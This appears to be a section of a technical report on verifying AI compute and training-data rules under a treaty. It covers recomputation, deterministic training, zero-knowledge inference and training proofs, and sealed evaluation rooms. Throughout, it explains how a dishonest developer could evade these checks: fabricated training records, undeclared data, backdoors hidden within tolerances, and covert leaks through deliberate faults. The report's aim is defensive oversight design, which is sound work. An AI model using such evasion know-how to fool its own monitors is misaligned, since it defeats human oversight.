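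*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem by using a hash of the whole dataset to set the random seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data changes the seed, the starting weights and the order, so a prover can't arrange the data to steer the training towards weights it already has.

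Choi and colleagues also found that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable new text. A verifier can use this to test whether each snapshot follows from the data listed for it, without repeating any training. They tried the test on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a snapshot every 1,000. When run on 1% of the data, their new tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training.

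The verifier can't use the memorisation test to check for text that the prover never listed. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% of computer code. The test missed both additions, but repeating the segment exposed them.

### What a tolerance lets through

All three proposals accept a repeated segment if it ends close enough to the recorded snapshot. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance has to be larger than the rounding error but much smaller than the distance between independently trained models. Many different sets of weights can fall within that tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) concludes that a match shows only that the declared step could have produced the next snapshot.

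A plausible history may be enough in an ownership dispute, but a treaty verifier also has to worry about small deviations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions of data and small changes to the weights. Such changes could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Other researchers have also produced false records that pass Jia and colleagues' original check, using less computation than honest training.

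Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested a current version of the procedure in 2,700 training runs. They combined statistics on the gradients with the repetition of random segments. None of the statistical detectors they tried could tell honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Repeating segments did catch the fabrications, at roughly the rate the sampling rule predicts. But the networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and the method wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, a rate of false accusations that a treaty could hardly survive.

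### Training that repeats exactly

A verifier who can reproduce every bit doesn't need a tolerance, but in 2021 exact reproduction looked infeasible. Even with the deterministic settings of PyTorch, a standard software library for training, Jia and colleagues only reduced the error over a whole run from about 0.97 to 0.58 for the smaller classifier, and didn't reduce it for the larger one.

The prospects for exact recomputation are much better now. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes routines whose results repeat exactly throughout training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek built them partly for its own debugging, so a treaty would require something developers already want. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

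*OPEN-1B* (2026) goes further by presenting a language model trained so that anyone can exactly repeat any step of its initial training on ordinary processors, Apple chips or consumer Nvidia GPUs. The release includes a snapshot for every 100 steps and all the data and code. *CertiSum* (2026) similarly aims to make training in a 4-bit number format produce identical bits across different platforms and different ways of dividing the model among chips.

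Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. The main arithmetic routines of *OPEN-1B* ran several times slower than standard ones. In *DASH*, making a common attention routine deterministic lowered its throughput by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling recovered part of the loss. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication for rewritten inference routines.

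Much of the difference probably depends on whether the results have to match on every kind of chip or only on one. Matching on one kind is less demanding, and a treaty can make it sufficient by giving the verifier some of the same chips that the prover uses. DeepSeek's figure is the most relevant to a frontier developer, but it comes from DeepSeek's description of its own work.

### How often to save a snapshot

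Frequent snapshots take up storage, while infrequent ones make each check longer. Consider a model that uses 10^12 weights for each token and trains on 6 × 10^7 tokens per step. At six operations per weight and token, one step takes

6 × 10^12 × 6 × 10^7 = 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

A checking facility with 1,000 accelerators, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, needs 15 minutes to repeat a training segment of 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4.5 seconds for the full centre of 200,000 accelerators.

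A snapshot takes up about 14 bytes per weight: two for the weight in the format used for most calculations, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that the optimiser needs for its next update. A model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token would therefore need 14 TB. A mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many weights in total would need 140 TB.

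A run of 10^26 FLOP has about 278,000 steps. The table uses the earlier price of €500 for a 28 TB drive.

| Snapshot every | Storage for the run | Cost of drives | Time to repeat one segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 3,900 PB | €69 million | 15 minutes |
| 10 steps | 390 PB | €7 million | 2.5 hours |
| 100 steps | 39 PB | €0.7 million | 25 hours |
| 1,000 steps | 3.9 PB | €70,000 | 10 days |

Saving a snapshot every 100 steps looks like a sensible compromise. The drives cost little compared with the data centre, and the checking facility can reach any step of the run in about a day. The training data need less than 40 TB, so the snapshots account for nearly all the storage.

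Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage 5- to 17-fold by choosing the segments during training. The prover commits to all the snapshots from one pass through the data, learns which segments the verifier has drawn, and deletes the other snapshots. With daily draws, the example run would need to store about 2.7 PB at a time, plus the segments already drawn. Saving a few hundred thousand euros this way hardly seems worthwhile, because a verifier who later became suspicious of a particular day could no longer examine its deleted segments.

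Computation is the bigger constraint. Repeating one segment of 100 steps takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, over 9,000 times as much as recomputing the 3,200 inference requests in the earlier example. If the verifier repeats 32 random segments, or 3,200 steps, this uses 1.2% of the original compute and takes the 1,000 accelerators 33 days. The chance of catching at least one false segment is 97% if a tenth of the segments are false, but about 3% if only three of the roughly 2,800 are.

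Three segments are negligible under a ceiling on compute, but they matter much more under a rule about data, because they contain 18 billion tokens, twice as many as Choi and colleagues used for their whole GPT-2 run. Checking 3,200 random single steps would take the same computation. If 0.1% of the run's steps were false, this would catch at least one of them about 96% of the time, even if the false steps were consecutive. To do this efficiently, the verifier needs a way to reach any step without repeating the ones before it.

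### Keeping the gradients

The prover could save the combined gradient of every step. At two bytes per weight, each gradient takes up 2 TB, a seventh of the size of a snapshot. The checking facility would load the nearest earlier snapshot and apply the saved gradients in order, which takes far less computation than recomputing them. It would then repeat only the step the verifier picked. Over the whole run, the gradients add up to about 560 PB, which would require €10 million of drives. If the full centre works on the run, its storage has to write about 440 GB per second.

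Recording all the gradient traffic between chips would take far more. If each copy of the model occupies 1,000 accelerators, the centre trains 200 copies at once. Each copy sends about 2 TB per step, so the traffic between them comes to

200 × 2 TB ÷ 4.5 seconds ≈ 89 TB per second.

That is about 1,100 times the traffic at the centre's boundary. Drives to store it for the whole run would cost around €2 billion, nearly 3,000 times as much as drives for the snapshots.

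A small random sample from network taps is still useful, because it comes from equipment that the verifier helps to control. Suppose a tap captures part of the gradients from step 57,381. The checking facility can load the snapshot from step 57,300 and repeat the next 81 steps, which takes about 20 hours. If the recomputed gradients match the sample, the declared run was using that link at that moment.

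### Reinforcement learning and late arrivals

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so the prover can't commit to the data at the start. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

The prover can instead commit to the data as the run produces them. For each rollout, the record must include the prompt, the random seed, the version of the weights that generated the text, and the score. It must also include the outputs of any tools the model used, because a web search, for example, may return different results a month later. Discarded rollouts must also stay in the record, or the verifier can't confirm that the declared grader rejected them. In the earlier example with three generated tokens for every one used in training, repeating the rollouts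 doubles the computation for a check.

Exact repetition seems possible for reinforcement learning too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the teams behind two open-source programs, SGLang and slime, have made it fully reproducible. Their work builds on SGLang's deterministic inference, which has an overhead of about 34%.

Asynchronous training makes the record more complicated. To keep chips from sitting idle, a developer may let some keep generating rollouts while others update the weights. A rollout can come from weights that are several versions old, and chance delays determine which rollouts arrive in time for the next update. Both problems also occur when groups of chips send in their gradients without waiting for each other.

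The checking facility can't reproduce those delays, so the prover has to log what each update used and in what order. This log is small, but the facility also needs every version of the weights that generated text. At two bytes per weight, each version takes 2 TB, and 10,000 updates would add 20 PB to the archive.

### Runs across several data centres

When several data centres share a run, no single site has the full record. If two centres, each with 100,000 accelerators, exchange gradients at every step, each sends the other about 440 GB per second, more than five times the boundary traffic of the larger centre. With an exchange every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, the average falls to about 0.9 GB per second. But the two copies of the model then differ between exchanges, so each site has to save its own snapshots, which doubles the storage.

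When a training run is split between two sites, the verifier can recompute a segment from one site if the prover also supplies the updates that arrived from the other. Gateways at both sites would hash the same transfer, so the verifier can compare their hashes. A match proves only that the update arrived unchanged. If the other site is undeclared, or belongs to a state outside the treaty, the verifier can't tell what data or how much computing went into the update. A treaty could require every site that contributes to a declared run to keep its own record and accept the same challenges.

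### Data, starting weights and procedure

A checked record shows the texts, code, settings and starting weights used in training, which a FLOP total does not. Shavit lists rules that a verifier could then enforce, such as a ban on training data that contain code for cyberattacks, or a limit on the share of steps that use reinforcement learning. A rule could also combine conditions, such as a cap on a model's test scores if its training included a large amount of reinforcement learning for programming.

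The record doesn't show where the texts came from. If another model wrote them, the run's total omits the compute used to produce them. Petrie and Aarne's three-month delay for outside data would partly address this problem.

Work done before the first snapshot creates a similar gap. If a run starts from random weights, the verifier can regenerate them from the declared seed and confirm that they had not already been trained. This is safer than testing whether the weights look random. When Jia and colleagues tried such a test on two classifiers, it flagged the weights after an average of seven steps of ordinary training for one and one step for the other. However, Choi and colleagues warn that an adversary can still exploit the choice of starting weights.

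But many runs start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues would require a record for that model as well, and for any model it started from. A new treaty couldn't require this at first, because many of the models in use would predate it. The verifier could hash their weights and check all later training, but would have to take the developer's word for the earlier data and compute. If the treaty limited total compute, the parties would have to agree on a compute figure for each of these older models, preferably a high one.

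Recomputation also covers only the runs that a developer has committed to. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let researchers experiment without recording every run and commit only to those they want checked. A state could train a forbidden model in the same way, without committing to the run. The declared run of 10^26 FLOP accounts for about 16% of the centre's accelerator-hours over 90 days. Even if the verifier repeated every step of it, they would still need evidence from compute accounts, chip inspections or taps to check the other 84%.

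## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and training

Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier check a prover's work without holding the model's weights. The prover generates the proof on its own hardware, and the verifier checks it on an ordinary computer. Recomputing the work would instead require loading the weights onto a checking machine in a facility that both sides trust.

### Checking arithmetic without repeating it

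Proving that a committed model gave a particular answer takes roughly five steps:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, once for each model.
2. The prover runs the model on the request, records the intermediate values and commits to that record.
3. A hash of the commitments supplies random numbers that the prover could not have known beforehand.
4. The random numbers select combinations of the committed values. The prover works these out and adds evidence that they match the commitments.
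5. The verifier checks that the combinations satisfy the equations of the model's arithmetic, with the request at one end and the answer at the other.

The verifier saves work because a random test can check a calculation for far less than it costs to do. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where (with semicolons between rows)

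A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 50).

The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say r = (3, 10). Multiplying B by r gives (75, 101), and multiplying A by that gives (277, 629). Multiplying C by r also gives (277, 629), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22 in C, the first number would have been 287 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test takes about 5,500 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a related test called sumcheck, in which the verifier needs only a few combinations of the committed numbers, not the matrices themselves.

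Such tests require both calculations to give exactly the same result, but an accelerator's rounding can make them differ even when C is correct. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only integers and looks up the values of more complicated functions in tables.

A proof can also cover a model one layer at a time. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) requires the commitment to each layer's output to match the commitment to the next layer's input, so the prover can't swap or skip a layer.

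### What the verifier still learns

Unless the prover masks the combinations in step 4 with random numbers, they reveal a little about the weights. Solberg's system has no masking, and he estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. At 3,200 challenges every 90 days, that would take about a year and a half. He intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

Masking the values usually doesn't hide the architecture, including the number and size of the layers, because the verifier needs it to know which equations to check. Masking usually doesn't hide the training procedure either. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking program contains this procedure, which is often a trade secret.

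The verifier normally also sees the request and the answer. Under a treaty these would be customers' conversations, so the prover would need to keep them hidden and prove that they match the gateway's hashes. This looks feasible. Proving Solberg's equations for one common hash function takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, although that figure leaves out some of the work.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports these results:

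| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving, on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The overhead in the last row is relative to the time vLLM takes to read the same text. Reading is faster than writing, so the overhead relative to a whole chatbot service is probably lower.

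At its average rate, FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove the same number from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

The prototype is still far from ready for treaty verification. It handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens of context. It also assumes the model always picks the highest-scoring token, while most chatbots choose partly at random. Someone who measures how long a proof takes might learn something about the weights. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove the protocol secure, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. A rival state would want to confirm that they do, since a bug in the checking program could let a false proof through.

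In the main benchmark, each proof covers one generated token per request, which is too little for a treaty because the prover could have altered the rest of the answer. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored answer against a looser rule. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that doing so made no measurable difference to speed.

ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require proof that a company serves only approved models. However, Ticong warns that a customer who gets the commitment only from the suspected service cannot independently identify the model. Safety testers could solve this by demanding proofs for the answers they receive, which would tie the test results to a commitment.

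### Proving only a sample

Proving everything the example centre does would be infeasible. The centre generates 4 × 10^8 tokens per second, and each H100 can prove 110 tokens per second, so the proofs would require about 3.6 million H100s, 18 times as many accelerators as the centre has. The proofs would also total more than 7 TB per second, about 90 times the traffic at the boundary.

With sampling, the cost depends on the number of challenges and not on the size of the centre. For 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each, the proofs take

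3,200 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 29,800 seconds,

or about 8 hours on one H100, out of the centre's 432 million accelerator-hours. They fill about 60 GB. Extra processor threads barely speed up a single check, so a verifier with 24 threads should check 24 proofs side by side. If they don't slow each other down, all 3,200 take about 47 minutes. Even 32,000 challenges would need only three and a half days on one H100.

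Proving longer requests costs more, but not prohibitively. Solberg's system proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. He puts the price at 6.4 cents per proof. At that price, 3,200 such proofs would cost about $205, and they would take up 450 GB of storage.

The overhead that makes proofs impractical for every customer is not an obstacle for a treaty. It matters more whether the prover can produce a valid proof for any honest answer the verifier picks.

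### Proofs that fit the model served

At present, the integer model usually can't reproduce a stored answer from ordinary floating-point inference. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 such answers, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. This is consistent with FlashProve's own measurements, cited by Solberg, in which the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At the lower rate, if the mismatches were independent, only about one in 1,100 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout, and longer answers would match less often.

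The verifier could accept some mismatches, but that would leave room for hidden data. Suppose the permitted computation gives the integer model's first choice a probability of 93.2% and a single runner-up the remaining 6.8%. Honest answers would contain an average of about 0.36 unexplained bits per token, so the verifier couldn't set the limit any lower. At that limit, the whole centre could leak 1 TB in about 15 hours, compared with 2.3 days at 0.1 bits per token. A test that also used the gap between the two scores would be tighter, but still looser than exact recomputation.

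*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps ordinary floating-point inference and proves random pieces of it, accepting results within a rounding tolerance. At the default settings, an answer can pass even if nearly half of the computation is wrong. Song, an independent researcher, designed the scheme to catch companies that substitute a cheaper model, and it may be enough for that purpose. Lowering the share of the computation that can be wrong to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. Proving inference for the main test model, which has only 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

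Solberg would have the company serve the integer model itself. His proofs cover every token of the answer, including the random choices, which follow from an agreed seed. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, compared with 83.2% for the original. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. The figure drops to 58% when the time to read the prompts is included, though Solberg attributes part of the gap to software that nobody has tuned yet.

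For a treaty, serving the integer model seems the best of these options because the check becomes pass or fail again. But its overhead applies to every request, not just the sampled ones. If that overhead reduced a centre's output by even a fifth, the centre would lose the work of 40,000 accelerators, while generating the proofs would occupy only one.

Like DeepSeek's batch-independent routines, the integer model gives the same output for every batch size, so the verifier can't detect extra requests from the output. As Song notes about his own scheme, a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. The verifier still needs the gateway and compute accounts.

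AI agents raise a further difficulty because their answers can depend on web searches or other outside sources. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover every computation of this kind. They can if the outside source signs its answers. A gateway could partly replace signatures, since its hashes can be used to check which search results arrived, though not who sent them.

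### Proving a limit on training compute

Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof also has to cover the backward pass and the weight updates, over hundreds of thousands of steps. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for networks far smaller than today's language models. Some later proofs don't verify the training arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor picks. The computation needed for this proof doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the proof can't be used to enforce a compute ceiling because it doesn't show how much computation the training used.

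*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for verifying frontier training runs with zero-knowledge proofs. The preprint includes cost estimates but not a working system.

Before the training run, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights, a description of the training procedure and a maximum number of FLOP. An auditor then picks random training examples, and the developer proves one step on them to show that its chips follow the description. During the run, the chips hash some of each layer's intermediate values at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later challenges random steps. The developer reruns each one and proves that randomly chosen numbers in it are correct and match the hashes.

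The proofs also carry a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t, which must stay at or below the committed maximum.

Proving that a training run stayed below a compute limit takes one addition and one comparison per step. The developer can publish the total or prove only that it is below the limit. In the second case, a rival learns a single aggregate fact, such as "this run used less than 10^26 FLOP", and never sees the exact weights, data and intermediate results behind the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to rules about data. Its proofs show that the developer kept to the agreed quotas without revealing the training examples, and they can also reveal coarse counts.

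The total is calculated from the declared architecture rather than measured, so the other checks have to establish that the model, data and number of steps were as declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy. If a developer trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs would reveal it with 99% probability. If the developer used 10% more than declared, it would take 49 checks. They estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000–25,000 for a $100 million training run.

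### Why the design needs network taps

Without the taps' independent record, all the evidence in the scheme would come from the developer, who could commit to a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. The taps also count the exchanges between servers, which should match the number of declared steps. The weaker version of the design uses network cards that sign their own records, which again requires trusting a chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a regime facing well-resourced adversaries needs taps owned by the auditor.

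Neither version sees the links inside a server. And like recomputation, a proof covers only the declared run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually performed, so they can't use the random test for matrices. Instead, they check 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each large matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. They estimate that proving one full training step for Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving every entry would take the same GPUs more than 170 years, so the proposal is affordable mainly because of sampling.

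### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge. Nobody has yet done this for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic, and their first target is a model with only a million weights. If that fails, they would have to redesign the protocol.

The scheme also needs a tap that can hash at least 400 Gb/s, a reliable way to match the bytes in a cable to the numbers in the training record, and exactly repeatable training. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, making training repeatable reduced its speed by 1.6–8.2%. Splitting each layer across several chips, as large runs do, could slow it further. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's might also contain 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, each of which could look like a deliberate change.

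The first version would also leave out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centres, and so would exclude most of today's leading models. FlashProve suggests that mixture-of-experts models pose no fundamental obstacle, though it proves only inference done in integer arithmetic.

The paper therefore demonstrates less than its title suggests. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, if work on the open problems goes well. A treaty that started earlier would have to check training by recomputation. It could still require developers to keep the hashes, snapshots and tap records from the start, since the design lets an auditor challenge archived steps after a run has ended.

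## Who sees the secrets during a check

Except for zero-knowledge proofs, methods of checking individual computations require a second machine, or a device beside the original one, that reads the unencrypted data. Aggregate methods need far less access, but the few figures they release can be more useful to a rival than thousands of test results.

The table compares the eight methods for the centre with 200,000 accelerators, using the volumes from earlier sections.

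| Method | Data captured | Data leaving the site | Computation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounts | A log of every workload, sometimes with code and transcripts | A total or a breakdown, a few bytes per report | Almost none |
| Chip telemetry | Nine readings a second per chip, 620 GB a day | One label per server per hour, 75 KB a day | A small classifier |
| Link limits | The state of the cables and limiters | Inspectors' reports | None |
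| Trusted hardware | A record of every operation, 173 TB a day | A signed statement per period | Repeating about 0.5% of the work |
| Boundary recording | All traffic in and out, 7 PB a day | Hashes, at least 2.8 MB a day | Hashing 80 GB per second |
| Recomputing inference | Prompt, answer, settings and weights for each challenge | A verdict per challenge | 3–30 server processors for a day per 3,200 requests |
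| Recomputing training | Snapshots, data and code, 39 PB for a run of 10^26 FLOP | A verdict per segment | 1.2% of the run's compute for 32 segments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The records behind each challenge, which the prover keeps | 60 GB of proofs per 3,200 requests | Eight hours on one H100 for those proofs |

The number of bytes leaving the site is a poor guide to how much a rival learns. The 60 GB of proofs reveal little beyond the model's architecture, but a quarterly total of only eight bytes shows how much a state can compute.

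Weights are most exposed when a verifier recomputes work or relies on trusted hardware. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor sees all of the accelerator's traffic. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the accelerator. These measures protect the weights from a thief, but not from a manufacturer that designed the guarantee processor to leak them.

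Customers' prompts are at risk as long as the prover keeps its archive of boundary traffic, even if the verifier never challenges them. Baker and colleagues list storing user data as one of the confidentiality concerns of verification. Training data face a similar risk while the prover keeps the record of a run, but a checking machine reads the data only if the verifier challenges a segment.

Recomputation in a sealed room can keep the architecture secret, whereas a zero-knowledge proof usually can't. Cankaya cites an exception that reveals only the model's approximate scale, but it works for convolutional networks, an older design used mostly for images.

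Cluster size is the hardest secret to keep, because a verifier can't tell whether a declaration covers all the chips without knowing how many there are. Compute accounts and telemetry also show how the prover divides its effort between research and service.

### The evaluation room

In Cankaya's system overview, the secure evaluation environment is a set of computers inside the prover's own data centre, cut off from every other network. It could be as small as three server racks. Confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. A challenge passes through the room in five steps:

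1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a fibre that carries light in one direction only. The outer end has a laser but no receiver, and the inner end has a receiver but no laser. The prover watches the fibre through splitters in case any light comes back.
2. The prover supplies the plaintext behind those hashes, with the weights and settings needed to repeat the computation. Splitters give every computer in the room the same copy.
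3. Three small clusters check the data separately. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each confirms the hashes, repeats the computation and screens the result against the treaty's rules.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, no answer leaves the room.
5. The agreed answer goes out in the same way as the gateway's hashes, through a device belonging to the prover and past splitters that let both sides read it. The device turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes anything hidden in the light itself.

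If everything is in order, the answer repeats the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has. If something is wrong, the answer points to the hashes of the suspicious data.

Repeating a large computation takes fast chips, and even their owner may not be sure that nobody has tampered with them. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster in two. A very simple computer, which its owner can examine thoroughly, holds the prover's recorded output, while a fast accelerator receives only the inputs. Without the recorded output, the accelerator can't fake a matching result and has to do the computation. This precaution doesn't work for the faster single-pass check of a chatbot's answer, because that check needs the recorded answer as an input.

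The room needs much stricter protection against leaks than the rest of the data centre. A few hundred bits per second leaking from the main halls may not matter much, because the verifier's aim there is to stop large results from getting out. In the room, a rival's programmable computer reads the weights and can pick out the most valuable bits. Cankaya writes that even a single-digit number of bits can matter. He leaves open whether each data centre should have its own room or several should share one. Sharing would leave fewer rooms to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets to another site.

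### Whose computer, and whose walls

A simpler room could have only one computer. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two such arrangements, which differ in who owns the computer and who controls the enclosure around it.

The prover can recompute the work on its own machine, inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The weights then stay on hardware the prover trusts. The verifier controls what goes in, so it can stop the machine from getting outside help, but it must also make sure that the machine did not arrive with the answers already stored. The prover's main worry is that the enclosure's walls could contain sensors that pick up information about the weights from the machine's radio emissions or power use.

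Alternatively, the verifier can bring its own machine and run it inside an enclosure that the prover controls. The verifier can then trust the calculation, but the prover has to load its weights and customers' conversations onto a rival's computer, and only the enclosure stops that computer from sending them to the verifier. The verifier can't take the computer back unless the prover is certain that its memory is empty. The verifier also has to guard a machine in the prover's building and make sure that nobody alters the verdict on its way out.

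For the most valuable weights, the prover's own machine seems the better choice. It might leak by accident, but a rival's machine could be built to leak, and a deliberate signal is much easier to pick up than an accidental one. The drawback is that the verifier gets weaker evidence. Cankaya's room provides stronger evidence because both sides trust the machine, but the prover still has to expose its plaintext to a rival's hardware.

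### A disclosure budget

The parties can agree beforehand on how much information may leave the room. A pass-or-fail answer carries at most one bit, so 3,200 challenges every 90 days can release at most about 13,000 bits, or 1.6 KB, a year. Leaking a 1 TB model at that rate would take more than 600 million years. But 13,000 bits could hold fifty 256-bit encryption keys, and customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into their prompts.

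If the computers are honest, the verifier learns far less than one bit from each answer, because both sides expect nearly every check to pass. A dishonest computer can't send a message by choosing its verdicts, since the other two would have to agree with it, but it can send one by disagreeing on purpose. The verifier notices that no answer has arrived, which Cankaya counts as one leaked bit per fault. A computer that could do this without limit could use all 13,000 bits.

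The parties therefore need a quota for faults. Suppose they allow ten a year and investigate if there are more. The verifier also sees which checks failed, so the message lies in the choice of ten checks out of 13,000:

log₂ C(13,000, 10) ≈ 115 bits.

That is more than one bit per fault, but less than half of one encryption key. The quota also limits how much more extra checks can reveal. With ten times as many challenges and the same quota of ten faults, the limit rises only to 148 bits. But the equipment would have to become more reliable to stay within the quota, because ten times as many checks will normally produce ten times as many accidental faults.

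A larger programme would need a more restrictive format for reporting results. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. Even one million separate answers a day could leak up to 46 MB a year, enough to hold a good deal of research. If the room instead reported once a day whether every check had passed, the limit would fall to 365 bits a year.

The room's computers can run new screening software, which lets the verifier look for violations that nobody had thought of when the treaty began. But the questions also need limits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the number of layers in a model with up to 1,024 layers. Both sides should therefore have to sign every program before the room runs it. Some rules need judgement, such as a ban on using a model for fraud, and Cankaya suggests that a language model could do the screening. He cites a protocol called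 Agentic Witnessing, in which the model reads private files and may reply only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". With four possible replies, each answer can carry up to two bits rather than one, so the annual limit would double.

No published design specifies how large the budget should be. The harm from a leaked bit depends on which bit it is, and a prover would probably want the budget to be smaller than any single key or password that might pass through the room.

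### Nuclear information barriers

Nuclear inspectors faced the same conflict between proof and secrecy. MacArthur explains in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that a state may want to show that its weapons plutonium matches a declaration when the plutonium's characteristics are classified. The proposed solution was an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that takes in the classified measurement and displays only an unclassified result.

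The barrier hid the weapon's radiation signature, which could reveal its design. *Hardware Security at the Limit*, a work on nuclear verification, describes devices that process such signatures and show only a pass or a fail. Some systems tested the object for an agreed attribute, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others checked whether the object matched a reference item.

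*Information barriers and authentication* sets two criteria for such a device. It must not release classified information to the monitoring party, and the monitoring party must be convinced that the display accurately represents the classified measurement. The host cares most about the first criterion and the inspector about the second, which specialists call the authentication problem. An AI evaluation room has to meet the same criteria.

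Cankaya gives two examples from warhead verification. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect fully, and showed inspectors only whether an item had passed. TRIS used custom hardware for a single task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum. Both used simple electronics because every extra function would have been another place to hide something.

Even so, mutual trust proved hard to establish. Whoever supplies the device could make it store the secret measurement or show a pass for a fake warhead. Testing can reveal faults, but it can't prove that the device has no hidden functions. Cankaya describes research in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of impurities in its silicon. The change added no circuitry and was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The inspector also can't easily take a device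 away for examination after it has measured a real warhead, because the host can't be sure that the device kept no record. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still calls trust in the measurement system a major challenge, more than 20 years after TRIS.

FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports on a proposal by R. Scott Kemp and colleagues for testing a warhead's structure and composition without revealing either. For the most sensitive step, protecting that information, they would use a physical version of a cryptographic hash instead of electronics or software.

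Cankaya's optical splitters follow a similar principle, since the only parts both sides must trust are pieces of glass. The evaluation room, however, needs complex processors to rerun a language model, so it uses several, none of which both sides have to trust. The nuclear record supports avoiding a shared processor, but it offers much less evidence that three rival computers, each reading a frontier model's weights, can be kept from leaking.

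### What aggregate figures reveal

A nuclear attribute test reveals something about the object even when the information barrier works perfectly, because a pass shows that the object contains at least the threshold amount of plutonium. Compute totals and labels also reveal something about the computing they describe, and they would be released repeatedly under a treaty.

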